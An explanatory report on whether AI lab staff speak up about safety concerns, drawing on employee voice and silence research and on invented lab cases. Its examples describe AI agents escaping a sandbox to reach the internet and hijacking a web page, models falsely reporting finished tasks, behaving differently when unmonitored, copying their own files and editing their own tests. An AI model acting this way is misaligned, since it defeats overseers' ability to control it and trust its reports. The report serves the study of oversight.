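# How Leaders' Communication Rules Affect Whether AI Lab Staff Raise Safety Concerns

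## What does raising a safety concern at an AI lab involve?

Raising a safety concern at an AI lab means telling someone with the power to act that an AI model, or the company's handling of it, could cause harm. AI labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that develop the most capable general AI models. Their staff work with each model before the public does, so they are often the first to see model misbehaviour. Misbehaviour is conduct that the developer did not intend and that could cause harm, such as deceiving users or entering computer systems without permission.

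Leaders of AI labs set rules on what staff may say about safety concerns, and to whom. Many of these rules have ordinary purposes, such as protecting trade secrets or withholding details of how a model broke into a system, which could help someone repeat the break-in. But the rules can also stop a warning from reaching someone who needs it, and staff who are unsure what a rule covers may say less than it allows. Most of the controlled research on when employees speak up comes from other industries, so it applies to AI labs by analogy and imperfectly.

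### Who sees a model misbehave

Evaluators run planned tests of what a model can and will do. Red-teamers attack it to find ways to make it fail. Engineers read logs, the automatic records of a model's actions, usually for another reason, such as a crashed job. Product staff hear from users. Other employees also find problems when they use unreleased models in their own work. In a July 2026 statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* (2026), OpenAI said that limited internal use of a model had exposed unwanted behaviour that its evaluations had missed.

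People review very little of what AI does inside the labs, however. Labs now run large numbers of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools and little supervision, and other AI systems do most of the monitoring. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects what the companies have disclosed about this. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work at any one time in August 2026. Its automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, and people read about 50 of those, which is at most one in a million of all transcripts. OpenAI's figures imply that between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of its internal coding sessions went on to further review. An employee who finds a problem in a log may therefore be the only person who ever reads that log.

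Outsiders see even less, because much of the misbehaviour occurs in models that only the lab's staff can use. Labs have no standard procedure for reporting publicly on such models, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), although laws in California and New York and a European code of practice call for some reports to regulators. Even when misbehaviour occurs on the open internet, outsiders may not know who is responsible. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* (2026) describes a case in which the public depended on OpenAI to explain, weeks later, whose agents had taken over a web page.

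### An engineer and a log

In an invented case, an engineer at a large AI lab maintains the test environment for a model that the company plans to release in two weeks. The environment is a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer where an agent can run code without affecting anything outside it. She opens a log to find out why a test ran slowly. The agent had a programming task and was not supposed to have internet access, but the log shows a request to an outside web address, a reply, and then forty minutes of further traffic. The agent then finished its task and received a high score, and the automated monitor did not flag any of this.

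The engineer is not on the safety team, did not design the test, and has seen only one log. The log contains no evidence of harm to anyone. She has signed a confidentiality agreement, and she knows that the head of product has promised customers the release date.

### The route to someone who can act

Noticing a problem is the easiest step to overlook, because a failure to notice leaves no record. If the test had run at normal speed, nobody would have opened the log. One of the four incidents in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) dates from January, but the company found it only in August, while assembling transcripts for an outside investigator.

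The engineer then has to decide what happened. A colleague may have left a network setting open and the agent used a connection that happened to be there, or the agent may have searched for a way out and taken it. The first case calls for a repair, while the second is a finding about the model that bears on whether the company should release it. Even specialists with every record can change their minds on this point. Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to operational failures, but in September judged that the models had reasoned with bias and acted recklessly. An engineer with other work to do may reasonably accept the harmless explanation and not raise the matter.

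If she is worried, she would normally tell her manager next. Many employees don't take this step. An article from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology gives two reasons, fear of the manager's reaction and a belief that nothing will change, and cites some evidence that the belief is the more common reason. A manager who is told has to interpret the log again, often under time pressure. Pistillo and colleagues infer from public documents that staff who receive a monitor's alert should either dismiss it as a false alarm or pause the agent within 30 minutes, though many reviews take far longer. Staff can misjudge an alert in good faith. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff looked into an alert about suspicious agent activity and decided that the test could continue.

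A manager who takes the log seriously will pass it to whoever can delay a release. People still make these decisions, and Pistillo and colleagues list chief executives, chief scientists, officers in charge of the lab's safety policy, and safety and security committees among them. The engineer wrote that the agent reached an outside address and went on using it for forty minutes, but by the time the concern reaches a committee, its papers may read "sandbox network fault, now fixed". Both descriptions are accurate, but only the engineer's gives the committee a reason to ask about the model. Something similar can happen between teams. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how one team saw agents reach the internet in late May, but the significance of this was not apparent to the leaders who handled a related incident in July.

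The board of directors sits above the committee and can overrule the chief executive, but it gets most of its information from the chief executive's staff. An engineer who thinks that management has suppressed her concern therefore needs a way to reach the board directly. If she takes the log to a regulator or the public, she may breach her confidentiality agreement and have to rely on whatever protection the law gives her. Private companies build most of the models in question, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that protection in the United States is generally weaker for private-sector employees than for public-sector ones. An official or a journalist may also be unable to check her account without the log.

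She need not take these steps in order, and a concern can die at any of them without anyone having decided to suppress it.

### Voice, silence and whistleblowing

Researchers call this behaviour voice, which means raising a problem, concern or idea at work with someone who could act on it. *Employee Voice and Silence* (Morrison, 2014) describes the upward form, in which employees volunteer suggestions, concerns or information about problems to someone higher in the organisation. Morrison's later review, *Employee Voice and Silence: Taking Stock a Decade Later* (2023), excludes talk among peers and reports to outsiders. On that definition, the engineer uses voice when she tells her manager, but not when she complains about the sandbox to peers over lunch.

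Silence is deliberately withholding a concern. An engineer who never opened the log, or who read it and honestly judged it harmless, is not silent in this sense. This makes silence hard to measure from outside, because an empty complaints inbox could mean either that a lab has no problems or that its staff are withholding concerns. Silence is also not simply the opposite of voice, since one person can report nine small faults in a month and withhold a tenth, serious one. Research reported in the 2023 review suggests that people have different motives for speaking up and for withholding concerns.

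Whistleblowing means disclosing suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it, inside or outside the organisation. A report to a board committee can qualify, although people generally use the word only for leaks to the press. Some laws protect internal reports as well as external ones.

Psychological safety is the belief that one will not be punished or humiliated for raising questions, concerns or mistakes. The term does not refer to the safety of a model. Because it is a belief about how others will react, staff can be afraid to speak up even at a lab that has never punished anyone for doing so. Morrison noted in a 2014 review that psychological safety is more closely tied to pointing out problems, as someone raising a safety concern does, than to making suggestions.

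Retaliation is punishing someone for raising a concern. It may be dismissal, or a lost project or poor appraisal that nobody outside the team would notice. The motive is hard to prove. Three people whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026 said the company was punishing them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Colleagues who watch such a dispute have to guess which account is true, and may adjust their own behaviour accordingly.

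### A dangerous model and a broken law

The engineer has a concern about a model, which is a claim that something could go wrong, whether or not any law covers it. A complaint of lawbreaking, by contrast, identifies a legal duty and alleges that somebody breached it. If the agent merely loaded a public web page, the lab may well have broken no law, but it would still want to understand how the agent got out of its sandbox before release.

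The distinction matters because many legal protections cover only reports of lawbreaking, as thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind pointed out in an open letter in June 2024. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) describe a hypothetical similar to the engineer's case, in which an employee foresees an agent's escape from a test environment, believes it to be a danger to the public, and warns a government body. They argue that it is unclear whether current American law would protect that employee.

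A safety concern can become a complaint that the lab has broken a promise. Labs publish safety frameworks, which set out the tests and safeguards they commit to. OpenAI invites staff to report possible violations of its framework, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). If the lab in the example had promised to investigate every sandbox escape before a release, the engineer could report a breach of policy without having to prove that the model is dangerous, which is much harder.

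The research on voice also doesn't fit the two equally well. Morrison's 2023 review counts ethical voice as the field's largest gap, since the standard questionnaires have no items on raising concerns about misconduct, harassment or fraud. The findings should therefore apply better to an engineer worried about a log than to one who believes her employer has lied to a regulator.

### Six kinds of communication rule

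A communication rule is any written or enforced limit or duty that leaders place on what staff say, to whom and through which channel. There are six kinds, and each affects the engineer differently.

| Kind of rule | What it governs | What it means for the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality duty | Passing on the company's non-public information | She may not show the log to an outsider, however neutral her purpose |
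| Non-disparagement clause | Criticising the company, even with facts that are already public | She may not say in public that the lab tests its models carelessly, in some contracts even after she leaves |
| Limit on outside contact | Speaking to journalists, officials or other researchers without permission | She may not ask a friend at a university whether other agents do this |
| Review before publication | Papers, talks and posts that need the company's approval | Her write-up of the escape may appear late, with cuts, or never |
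| Limit on internal discussion | Which colleagues may see or discuss a matter | She may not post the log where the people most likely to recognise the behaviour would see it |
| Duty or channel to report | Where staff should take a concern, and sometimes whether they must | She has a named person to tell, and perhaps no choice about telling |

A confidentiality duty covers information, whether flattering or not, while a non-disparagement clause covers criticism, even if it reveals nothing new. People often confuse the two. One phone call to a reporter could breach both, as well as a limit on outside contact.

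Limits on sharing information inside a company get less public attention than limits on talking to the press, but they take effect earlier in the process of raising a concern. For instance, OpenAI's framework lets employees ask for a summary of test results but withholds highly sensitive information, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Such a restriction may be prudent, but it may also leave an engineer with a puzzling log unable to learn that another team has seen the same thing.

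Leaders can relax any of these rules when they wish. For example, Anthropic agreed to let its employees share confidential information with METR, the organisation investigating its incidents. A reporting channel gives staff another way to raise concerns, but it leaves them with fewer options if they are told to use nothing else.

### The written rule, its enforcement and the signals around it

Staff respond to the text of a rule, to whether the company enforces it, and to signals from leaders that appear in no document. In the engineer's lab, no policy discourages anyone from reporting a sandbox escape, and the company has never disciplined anyone for reporting one. But last spring a colleague held up a launch over what proved to be a false alarm, and the research director joked about it in front of the whole department. The engineer was there, and the joke may influence her more than the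 policy does.

The layers can also differ in the opposite way, with a severe written rule that is not enforced. Many staff at Google DeepMind in London signed a non-disparagement clause as a condition of employment, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, which draws on reporting by The Washington Post. It is uncertain whether Google would ever invoke the clause, or legally could. One employee thought this hardly mattered, since even an unenforceable clause is there "to basically intimidate people". Google says that it does not apply the restriction to former employees and has changed the contracts of new hires, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind: contracts ban criticism for life* (2026), but researchers want the older contracts changed too. Their demand makes sense even if Google means what it says, because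 a later management could decide to use any clause still in the contracts.

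## Why do employees stay silent about problems they see?

Employees who keep quiet about a problem usually expect that speaking up will hurt them, change nothing, or both. They learn to expect this partly from how managers behave and partly from what colleagues say about that behavior. A whole workforce can therefore withhold the same concern, even though each employee decides separately.

### How a workforce falls silent

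Organisational silence occurs when many of an organisation's employees withhold information about problems. The idea comes from a theory that the management scholars Morrison and Milliken published in 2000. Their *Sounds of Silence*, a shorter version of the theory, traces this silence to managers rather than to timid staff.

Employee silence begins with managers' fear of negative feedback. Most people dislike criticism and tend to ignore it, dismiss it as inaccurate or attack whoever delivers it. Managers may feel a particular need to avoid looking weak or incompetent, and they see criticism from subordinates as less accurate and more threatening than criticism from above. Many managers also believe, but rarely say, that employees are self-interested and untrustworthy, that top management knows best, and that agreement is a sign of a healthy organisation.

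These fears and beliefs shape how managers run the company. Managers who think staff are selfish and poorly informed see little point in consulting them, so they keep decisions at the top and do without surveys or other procedures that would carry criticism upward. When employees object to a plan, these managers assume the employees feel threatened by it or have misunderstood it. They show annoyance at bad news and ask for opinions mainly from people likely to agree. A head of product with these habits might hear the engineer's account of her log as another attempt to slow down a launch.

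Employees then interpret this behaviour together. They see that they have few ways to reach senior managers and that those managers dismiss objections, and they conclude that speaking up is dangerous or not worth the effort. Morrison and Milliken call this shared conclusion a climate of silence. It grows stronger where people resemble one another, stay for years and depend on each other's work, because they talk more. The information they share is often second-hand and sometimes wrong. For example, an employee dissents and soon afterwards misses an expected promotion. Colleagues assume this was a punishment and spread the story, and people come to believe that critics are punished, whatever the real reason for the decision.

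The process also sustains itself. Employees who feel shut out become less committed and less trusting, which seems to confirm the managers' low opinion of them. Senior managers may mistake the silence for agreement, so errors persist and they don't know they are missing information.

Later studies have tested parts of the 2000 theory. Vakola and Bouradas (2005), in *Antecedents and consequences of organisational silence*, surveyed 677 employees and found that employees' perceptions of top managers' attitudes, supervisors' attitudes, and opportunities to communicate predicted silence.

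In a more demanding test, *Speaking Up in Groups* (Morrison, Wheeler-Smith and Kamdar, 2011) surveyed 253 engineers in 42 work groups at a large chemical company in India. The engineers reported whether members of their group thought it was safe to speak up and felt able to do so effectively, and the group leaders separately rated how much each engineer spoke up. Engineers spoke up more in groups where these beliefs were stronger, even after the researchers controlled for each engineer's satisfaction, attachment to the group and own impression of its climate. Because the survey took place at a single time, speaking up a lot could also have led groups to believe that it was safe.

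The groups also differed more than the theory would suggest. Their average scores ranged from 2.86 to 5.79 on a seven-point scale, even though they all belonged to one division. If AI labs are similar, one team may discuss a strange log freely while another in the same lab keeps quiet, and a lab-wide average would hide the difference.

### What forty employees kept from their bosses

*An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) examined individual decisions through interviews with 40 full-time employees from consulting, finance, pharmaceuticals and other industries, recruited from part-time business classes at a large urban university. Thirty-four of them (85%) had at least once felt unable to raise an important issue with someone above them. About half said they generally felt comfortable speaking up, so more than a third must have felt comfortable in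 general and still held something back.

The most common topic was the competence or performance of a colleague or boss, which 37.5% had felt unable to raise. Problems with how the organisation worked, or ideas for improving it, came next (35%), followed by pay (27.5%), disagreement with company policies or decisions (22.5%), and ethics or fairness (20%). One man at a non-profit said of its project directors: "When there are holes in the research process, we generally don't say anything". The engineer's concern looks like a process problem and also belongs to the most common topic, because reporting that an agent got out of its sandbox implies that somebody built the sandbox badly.

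Respondents could give several reasons for their silence. The five main fears and beliefs were these:

| Reason | Share of the 40 | What one respondent described |
|---|---|---|
| Being seen as a troublemaker or complainer | 30% | A banker's influence depended on seeming agreeable |
| Damaging a relationship | 27.5% | A research engineer relied on a partner for information and did not want to offend him |
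| Futility | 25% | A man in entertainment thought that his superiors were unable to hear him |
| Retaliation or punishment | 22.5% | Another engineer saw rewards go to people who went along with the plan |
| Harming someone else | 20% | A woman in finance would have put a boss she liked in a bad position |

Respondents also cited their own inexperience or low rank (32.5%), a hierarchical or unsupportive organisation (30%), and a poor relationship with their supervisor (20%).

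Employees have reason to fear being labeled troublemakers. Milliken and colleagues describe how the damage could build up. Once people see an employee that way, they hear her next question as more trouble. They trust her less, leave her out of discussions and cooperate less, so her work suffers and eventually so do her prospects. This can happen without a manager punishing her, so a policy against retaliation would do little to prevent it.

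The sample is too small to rank the reasons, since ten people mentioned futility and nine mentioned retaliation. The respondents were also fairly young and were recalling past events. The 85% figure shows that withholding a concern is a common experience, but not what share of concerns people withhold. The researchers suspected that the figure was, if anything, too low, because business students like to think of themselves as people who speak up.

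### A formula for the decision

Milliken and colleagues liken the choice to an expected-utility calculation, in which a person weighs each possible outcome by how likely it seems. A simple version is:

speak if *qB* > *pC* + *e*

Here *q* is the chance that the report changes the outcome, and *B* is the value of that change to the employee. The chance of a penalty is *p*, the harm it would do the employee is *C*, and the effort of making the report is *e*.

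Suppose the engineer thinks her report has a one-in-ten chance of changing how the lab handles the release (*q* = 0.1), and she values that change at 100 (*B* = 100). She puts the chance of a penalty at one in fifty (*p* = 0.02), the harm it would do her at 200 (*C* = 200), and the effort of writing up the log at 2 (*e* = 2). The left side is 0.1 × 100 = 10 and the right side is 0.02 × 200 + 2 = 6, so she speaks. The numbers are invented, and nobody could measure the real ones precisely, but they show how easily her decision could change. She would stay silent if her estimate of *q* fell below 0.06 or her estimate of *p* rose above 0.04.

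*B* includes only what the change is worth to the engineer. If the model could harm thousands of people, they would gain far more from her report than she would, while most of *C* would fall on her. She could therefore weigh the matter carefully and still stay silent about a problem that the public would badly want her to report.

The same applies to *q*, which measures only the difference her own report makes. If three colleagues have also seen the log, she may expect one of them to report it, and each of them may expect the same of her. Such shared knowledge seems common. In the 2003 interviews, 26 of the 34 people who had held something back suggested that colleagues knew about the issue and also felt uncomfortable raising it.

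Milliken and colleagues point out that a formula like this leaves out emotion. Frightened people more readily remember things that fit their fear, so they may overestimate the danger, which would mean a higher *p* in the formula. *Calculus of Voice*, a guide to research on speaking up, describes the weighing as rapid and usually unconscious. Some of the estimates may also come from implicit voice theories (taken-for-granted beliefs about when speaking up is risky or out of place) rather than from anything the employer has done.

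Employees can also soften a message by hedging it or phrasing it as a question. Suppose the engineer could report "a network setting that may need checking" with no risk of a penalty but only a 3% chance of affecting the release. That report is worth 3 − 2 = 1 to her, while the full report is worth 10 − 6 = 4, so she makes the full report. If *p* doubles to 0.04, the full report is worth nothing to her, so she makes the softened one instead. The lab would then record that an employee had spoken up, but its leaders would not have learned what she saw.

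### Fear and futility

In the formula, fear corresponds to a high *pC* and futility to a low *q*, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the other. If the engineer believes that nobody will act on her report and puts *q* at 0.01, the left side is 1, which is less than the effort of writing the report. She would stay silent even if the lab guaranteed that nobody would punish her. If she is instead certain that the lab will act (*q* = 1) but sees a one in two chance of a penalty, the left side is 100 and the right side is 102, so she still stays silent. The lab would have to show her that reports lead to action in the first case and protect her from punishment in the second.

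In surveys, employees tend to cite futility more often than fear as their reason for staying silent. Lean Blog's *Is Fear the Only Reason Employees Don’t Speak Up at Work?* (2015), which quotes the researchers, reports that 26% of respondents to a 2009 national survey in the United States had withheld problems or ideas because they felt speaking up was futile, while 20% had done so because they feared personal consequences. In a large multinational company, futility was 1.8 times as common as fear as a reason for withholding ideas from a direct supervisor. A BusinessDay article based on 439 full-time employees from the national survey adds that bosses often fail to notice self-censorship, partly because the same employees speak up at other times.

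The strongest evidence for treating voice (speaking up) and silence as separate problems comes from a meta-analysis, *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* (Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, 2021). It found that the two were almost independent, with a correlation of −0.15. If silence were simply the absence of voice, the correlation would be close to −1. The two are opposites only on a single issue, which an employee either raises or does not.

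Voice and silence also had different main predictors. *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, a meta-analysis of 162 papers, covered more than 50,000 respondents for voice and about 12,500 for silence. Perceived impact, the belief that speaking up will make a difference, accounted for 67% of the explained variation in voice, and psychological safety for 28%. For silence, psychological safety accounted for 85% and perceived impact for 11%. The researchers attribute this difference to separate motivational systems, with people speaking up to achieve something and staying silent to avoid harm to themselves.

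A second study followed employees for six months and found the same pattern. Perceived impact and psychological safety predicted later voice and silence, but voice and silence did not predict later beliefs about impact or safety. This makes it less likely that people adjust their beliefs to justify what they have already done, although only an experiment could settle the question.

These findings differ from the surveys, in which people who withheld something cited futility more often than fear. The surveys recorded the reasons people gave, whereas these findings show which beliefs are associated with more silence. People may also find it easier to tell a researcher "nobody would have listened" than "I was afraid". The size of the gap depends on what counts as fear. In the 2003 interviews, people cited futility slightly more often than retaliation, but less often than fear of a bad label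 or fear of a damaged relationship.

A lab that visibly acts on reports should therefore expect more of them, but perhaps mainly about matters staff already felt safe raising. Protecting staff from punishment, or giving them an anonymous channel, should do more to bring out the concerns they are withholding. A count of reports would not show whether these measures had worked, because staff can report more problems and still stay silent about others.

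Fear of speaking up and the belief that it is futile may be harder to separate in real teams. In the study by Morrison and colleagues, groups that thought it was safe to speak up also tended to think they could do so effectively (a correlation of 0.79), and the two beliefs predicted speaking up about equally well. Managers who punish bad news may also tend to ignore it.

### Suggestions and warnings

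Researchers distinguish promotive voice, which offers a suggestion, from prohibitive voice, which warns of a problem. Safety concerns are usually warnings, so research on suggestion schemes may not predict well whether AI lab staff will raise them.

Chamberlin, Newton and Lepine (2017) found in *A Meta-Analysis of Voice and Its Promotive and Prohibitive Forms* that people who made more suggestions tended to have better job performance, while people who gave more warnings tended to have worse. This correlation has several possible explanations. For example, supervisors may give lower ratings to people who bring bad news, or people with troubled projects may have more to warn about. Employees may not care which explanation is right if they see that people who give warnings do less well.

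More than a third of the factors the researchers examined related differently to suggestions than to warnings. These included psychological safety, commitment to the organisation, a sense of responsibility, and the leader's openness. Averaging the two kinds of speaking up can therefore mislead. The study of Indian engineers has this weakness, because the items that leaders rated included speaking up with ideas for new projects.

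Giving a warning also raises the speaker's anxiety, whereas making a suggestion raises pride, according to Morrison's 2023 review, *Employee Voice and Silence*. The review also describes research in which supervisors gave high-status employees more credit for speaking up, even when lower-status employees did it more often. A junior engineer who gave a warning would therefore feel more anxious and get less credit for it.

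She could turn her warning into a suggestion, such as blocking outside connections from the lab's test environments. That would be easier to say and would probably please her manager. But the lab might then fix the sandbox without asking whether the model had searched for a way out.

### The engineer's position at an AI lab

The research above comes from banks, hospitals, chemical plants and other workplaces. The formula gives some idea of how an AI lab might differ, but what follows is inference. Only evidence from AI workers could show how often these pressures determine whether they speak up.

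*C* could be very large. Many lab employees receive part of their pay in company shares and may forfeit any unvested shares if they leave or lose their job. Few companies build the most capable models, so someone who gets a bad reputation at one has few others to apply to. An employee whose visa depends on the job may also have to leave the country. If these risks raised *C* from 200 to 1,000 in the engineer's case, the right side would rise from 6 to 22 and she would stay silent, even though she still thinks a penalty is very unlikely.

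The risks of speaking up vary between people. A well-known researcher whose shares have vested and whom other labs would gladly hire risks much less than a new engineer on a work visa. Research suggests that such differences in power matter. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* describes three studies, including a laboratory experiment and a survey of healthcare workers, in which feeling powerless played a key role in silence. Inexperience was also one of the most common explanations for silence in the 2003 interviews, and labs employ many newcomers because they have grown quickly.

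*B* may be higher too, because some people join AI labs to make AI safe and care a great deal about preventing a dangerous release. With *C* at 1,000, the engineer would speak if *B* were above 220. But belief in the mission can also lower *B*. An employee who thinks her lab is more careful than its rivals may worry that a delay would help a less careful company and that a public dispute would damage the cause.

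Commitment also seems to have more effect when a group believes that speaking up is safe and worthwhile. Among the engineers in India, Morrison and colleagues found that those who identified strongly with their group spoke up more. Each extra point of identification on a five-point scale went with 1.21 more points on a seven-point scale of speaking up where the group's shared beliefs were favourable, but only 0.33 more where they were unfavourable. Identifying with a team is not the same as believing in a mission, but the result suggests that a lab cannot rely on hiring people who care about safety if their teams believe that speaking up is dangerous or useless.

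Morrison and Milliken expected silence most in companies with many layers of hierarchy, long-serving top teams and a strategy of keeping costs low. A young AI lab that spends heavily on research may have few of these features. But its leaders could still dislike bad news, and its staff depend heavily on one another's work, which, in the theory, helps beliefs about speaking up spread.

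## Which unspoken beliefs stop people from speaking to their superiors?

*Implicit Voice Theories* (Detert and Edmondson, 2011) argues that employees often don't get as far as weighing the value of a report against its risks. They hold general, taken-for-granted beliefs, which the paper calls implicit voice theories, about how people in authority react to criticism and questions. These beliefs can rule out speaking up before employees consider the specific case.

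### Beliefs that people bring to work

Detert and Edmondson worked with a company where some employees had ways to raise problems but still said that they were too afraid to speak or that speaking was useless, as Knoll, Neves and colleagues recount in *A multi-level approach to direct and indirect relationships between organizational voice climate*. To explain this seemingly irrational behaviour, Detert and Edmondson proposed that people learn how to treat authority from parents, teachers and sports coaches, long before their first job, and later apply the same lessons to managers.

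An implicit theory works as an if-then rule that links a type of person, such as a boss, to a way of behaving around them. One such rule is "if someone is in charge, then don't correct them in front of others." The rule saves effort, and people who have learned it stop checking whether it is true. They also have few chances to check, because an employee who says nothing never finds out that her manager would have thanked her. *Empowered to Break the Silence* points out that job descriptions rarely require people to volunteer ideas, so employees usually aren't punished for staying silent.

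An "implicit" belief, in this sense, can be conscious. If someone asked the engineer whether it is wise to contradict a manager in a meeting, she could probably say what she believes. Knoll and colleagues argue that people are unaware of how the belief affects them, so the engineer may think she kept quiet because the log was unimportant.

People can also stay silent without feeling afraid. Detert and Edmondson write in the 2011 paper, quoted in Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*, that "voice seems risky because it seems wrong or out of place". *Silenced by Fear* (Kish-Gephart, Detert and colleagues, 2009) describes a similar shortcut among frightened employees, who quickly match a situation to what they already believe about such situations. They may know that they are choosing silence, but they have not compared it with the alternatives.

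Psychological safety concerns how particular people, usually one's own team, would react, while an implicit voice theory concerns bosses in general. An employee can therefore like and trust her manager and still feel that certain things shouldn't be said to a manager.

### The five beliefs

Detert and Edmondson identified five such beliefs. The examples from AI labs below are all invented.

Many people assume that whoever built something will take criticism of it personally. One questionnaire item states that a person who helped to create a routine is likely to be offended when others suggest changes. Suppose a researcher finds that a lab's training process gives high scores to a model that falsely reports finishing its tasks. Her manager designed the scoring method and is well known for it. He might be grateful to hear about the problem, but she has no way of knowing and assumes that he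 would feel attacked. She therefore fixes the few examples she has found and does not mention the method.

A second belief is that people need solid data or a solution before they speak up. People who hold it agree that presenting "underdeveloped, under-researched ideas to your group is never a good idea", and that they must be able to answer every question to look good. For example, a red-teamer might notice that a model behaves differently in two of 300 conversations, both of which contained a hint that nobody was monitoring the model. He can't reproduce or explain the behaviour, so he decides to wait until he has a proper result. The company releases the model while he is still collecting examples.

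The third belief is that going over the boss's head is disloyal. The questionnaire items cover speaking up in front of the boss's own superiors, for instance by asking a question the boss may be unable to answer. For example, an evaluator might tell her manager that a model tried to copy its own files, then hear nothing for three weeks. She might go to the head of safety's weekly open hour to raise it, but ask about the hiring plan instead because her manager is in the room.

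People may also believe that they should never embarrass the boss in public, even when nobody more senior is present, and that the boss should hear about a problem privately first and have time to prepare. For example, at a team meeting, a manager shows a chart of how often a model deceives users, with the rate falling. An analyst realises that the chart leaves out every test that crashed, including some of the worst ones. She plans to tell him afterwards, but he leaves early for another meeting, and by morning the chart is in the release documents. Her colleagues, who might have known why those tests crashed, never discussed the omission.

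The last belief is that speaking up damages a career. It comes closest to ordinary fear of punishment, and someone could reach it by careful thought. It is an implicit theory when a person applies it without looking at their own workplace. For example, an engineer in his second month at a lab might see a coding agent edit the tests that are supposed to check its work. He has never seen this lab punish anyone, but he learned at an earlier job that people who point out faults get poor appraisals, so he leaves the matter to someone more senior.

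Each belief is also reasonable advice in many situations. Checking the facts before raising an alarm saves time, and most managers prefer to hear bad news in private. This probably helps the beliefs survive, and it makes them hard to argue against. They become a problem when someone applies them to a concern that cannot wait.

### From interviews to a questionnaire

Detert and Edmondson developed the theory in four studies. The first used interviews, which Edmondson describes in HR Magazine's *The importance of psychological safety*. The two researchers asked more than 230 employees of a multinational high-tech company, from all levels, regions and functions, about times when they had or had not spoken up to someone above them. The employees held back ideas for improving the work as well as bad news. This surprised the researchers, because a helpful suggestion ought to be safe. Their silence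 makes more sense if the employees were following general rules about authority rather than judging the danger of each message.

Detert and Edmondson had interviewed people at only one company, so in their second study they used a survey to find out whether people elsewhere held the same beliefs. In the third and fourth studies, they turned the five beliefs into a questionnaire with four items for each. They then tested whether it measured something different from existing scales, and whether it helped to predict silence after accounting for other known causes, including personality traits, attitudes to work and features of the workplace. They concluded that the beliefs are widely held and add significantly to the explanation of silence.

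Knoll and colleagues tested how much these beliefs add to predictions of silence. They used ten of the twenty items to survey 696 employees in 129 teams at 67 organisations in Portugal, in industries such as hospitality, finance and health. Employees also reported whether they had stayed silent about problems at work in the past six weeks, and whether they did so out of fear or out of resignation, the belief that nothing would change. The manager's openness, the company's general climate for speaking up, and basic facts such as length of service together explained about 12% of the variation in fearful silence and 25% of the variation in resigned silence. Adding the beliefs raised these figures to 27% and 34%.

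The beliefs therefore mattered more for fearful silence, where including them more than doubled the share of variation the researchers could explain, though most of it remained unexplained. The average employee scored slightly above the midpoint of the scale for the beliefs, but average scores for silence were low. Many people seem to hold these beliefs to some degree and still speak up.

### Whether teams share the beliefs

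Knoll and colleagues think that people learn these beliefs at work as well as in childhood, which would mean a lab could do more than hire different people. A newcomer arrives with her own beliefs, watches what happens when a colleague challenges the manager, and talks it over with the team, much as in Morrison and Milliken's climate of silence. After this has happened enough times, people stop discussing whether to speak up because they feel they know the answer. For example, nobody suggests raising a problem when the chief executive visits, and team members may not remember ever deciding against it.

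The survey gives this account some support. About 23% of the variation in the beliefs lay between teams, so members of the same team held more similar beliefs than chance would predict. Teams that rated their manager as more open held the beliefs less strongly. The company's general climate made no detectable difference to the beliefs once the researchers had accounted for the manager, although many of the companies had few respondents. People's silence seemed to depend on their colleagues' beliefs as well as their own. Resigned silence was more common in teams whose members held the beliefs more strongly on average, and fearful silence was more common in companies whose employees did.

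Glassenberg (2012), in *Exploring Implicit Voice Theories at Work*, inferred instead that the workplace has little effect on these beliefs, because they did not cluster in teams in the four organisations he studied. The beliefs still helped explain what people withheld, even after accounting for personality and working conditions, and partly explained why people who dislike conflict withhold more.

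The two results differ less than they seem to. Even in the Portuguese survey, more than three quarters of the variation in beliefs was between people in the same team, and the manager's openness and the other measured factors together explained only about 4% of the variation. Knoll and colleagues also acknowledge that a team's members can become more alike in their beliefs without anyone changing their mind, if a manager hires people who rarely object or if those who do object leave. The safest reading is that people mostly bring these beliefs with them to a team, which may then strengthen or weaken them somewhat.

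### Problems with measuring an unspoken belief

The main evidence for the theory comes from asking people to rate statements about bosses and then asking them how often they stay silent. Someone unhappy at work may give gloomy answers to both, which would produce a correlation even if the belief had no effect on behaviour. People might also adopt a belief afterwards to excuse a silence they regret.

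*Managing Insidious Barriers to Upward Communication in Organizations* (Starbuck, 2016) found that which beliefs predicted speaking up depended on who rated it. Starbuck surveyed 1,032 employees of an investment firm and had supervisors rate how much their staff spoke up. Only one of the five beliefs, that one should not embarrass the boss in public, predicted the supervisors' ratings. The other four beliefs, but not that one, predicted employees' own ratings of how much they spoke up.

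This is a serious problem for the theory, though supervisors' reports are imperfect too. Supervisors cannot see what their staff withhold, and they may not remember concerns raised informally. Starbuck also measured how much people spoke up, and the meta-analysis by Sherf and colleagues showed that this is a poor guide to how much they withhold.

It is also unclear whether the five beliefs are all parts of one underlying belief, that challenging authority is risky or improper. Detert and Edmondson treated them that way but did not report the statistics needed to check this. When Knoll and colleagues compared people within teams, three of the beliefs fitted the pattern well, but the need for solid data and the rule against embarrassing the boss in public did not. An employee who holds only one of the five might stay silent because of it, and an average across all five could miss her.

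A questionnaire also records only what people say about bosses when they have time to think, whereas the theory is partly about what they do in a meeting when they have a few seconds to decide. Knoll and colleagues suggest using reaction times to study these quick decisions, and other methods for slower ones, such as whether to put a problem in a report.

### Can the beliefs change?

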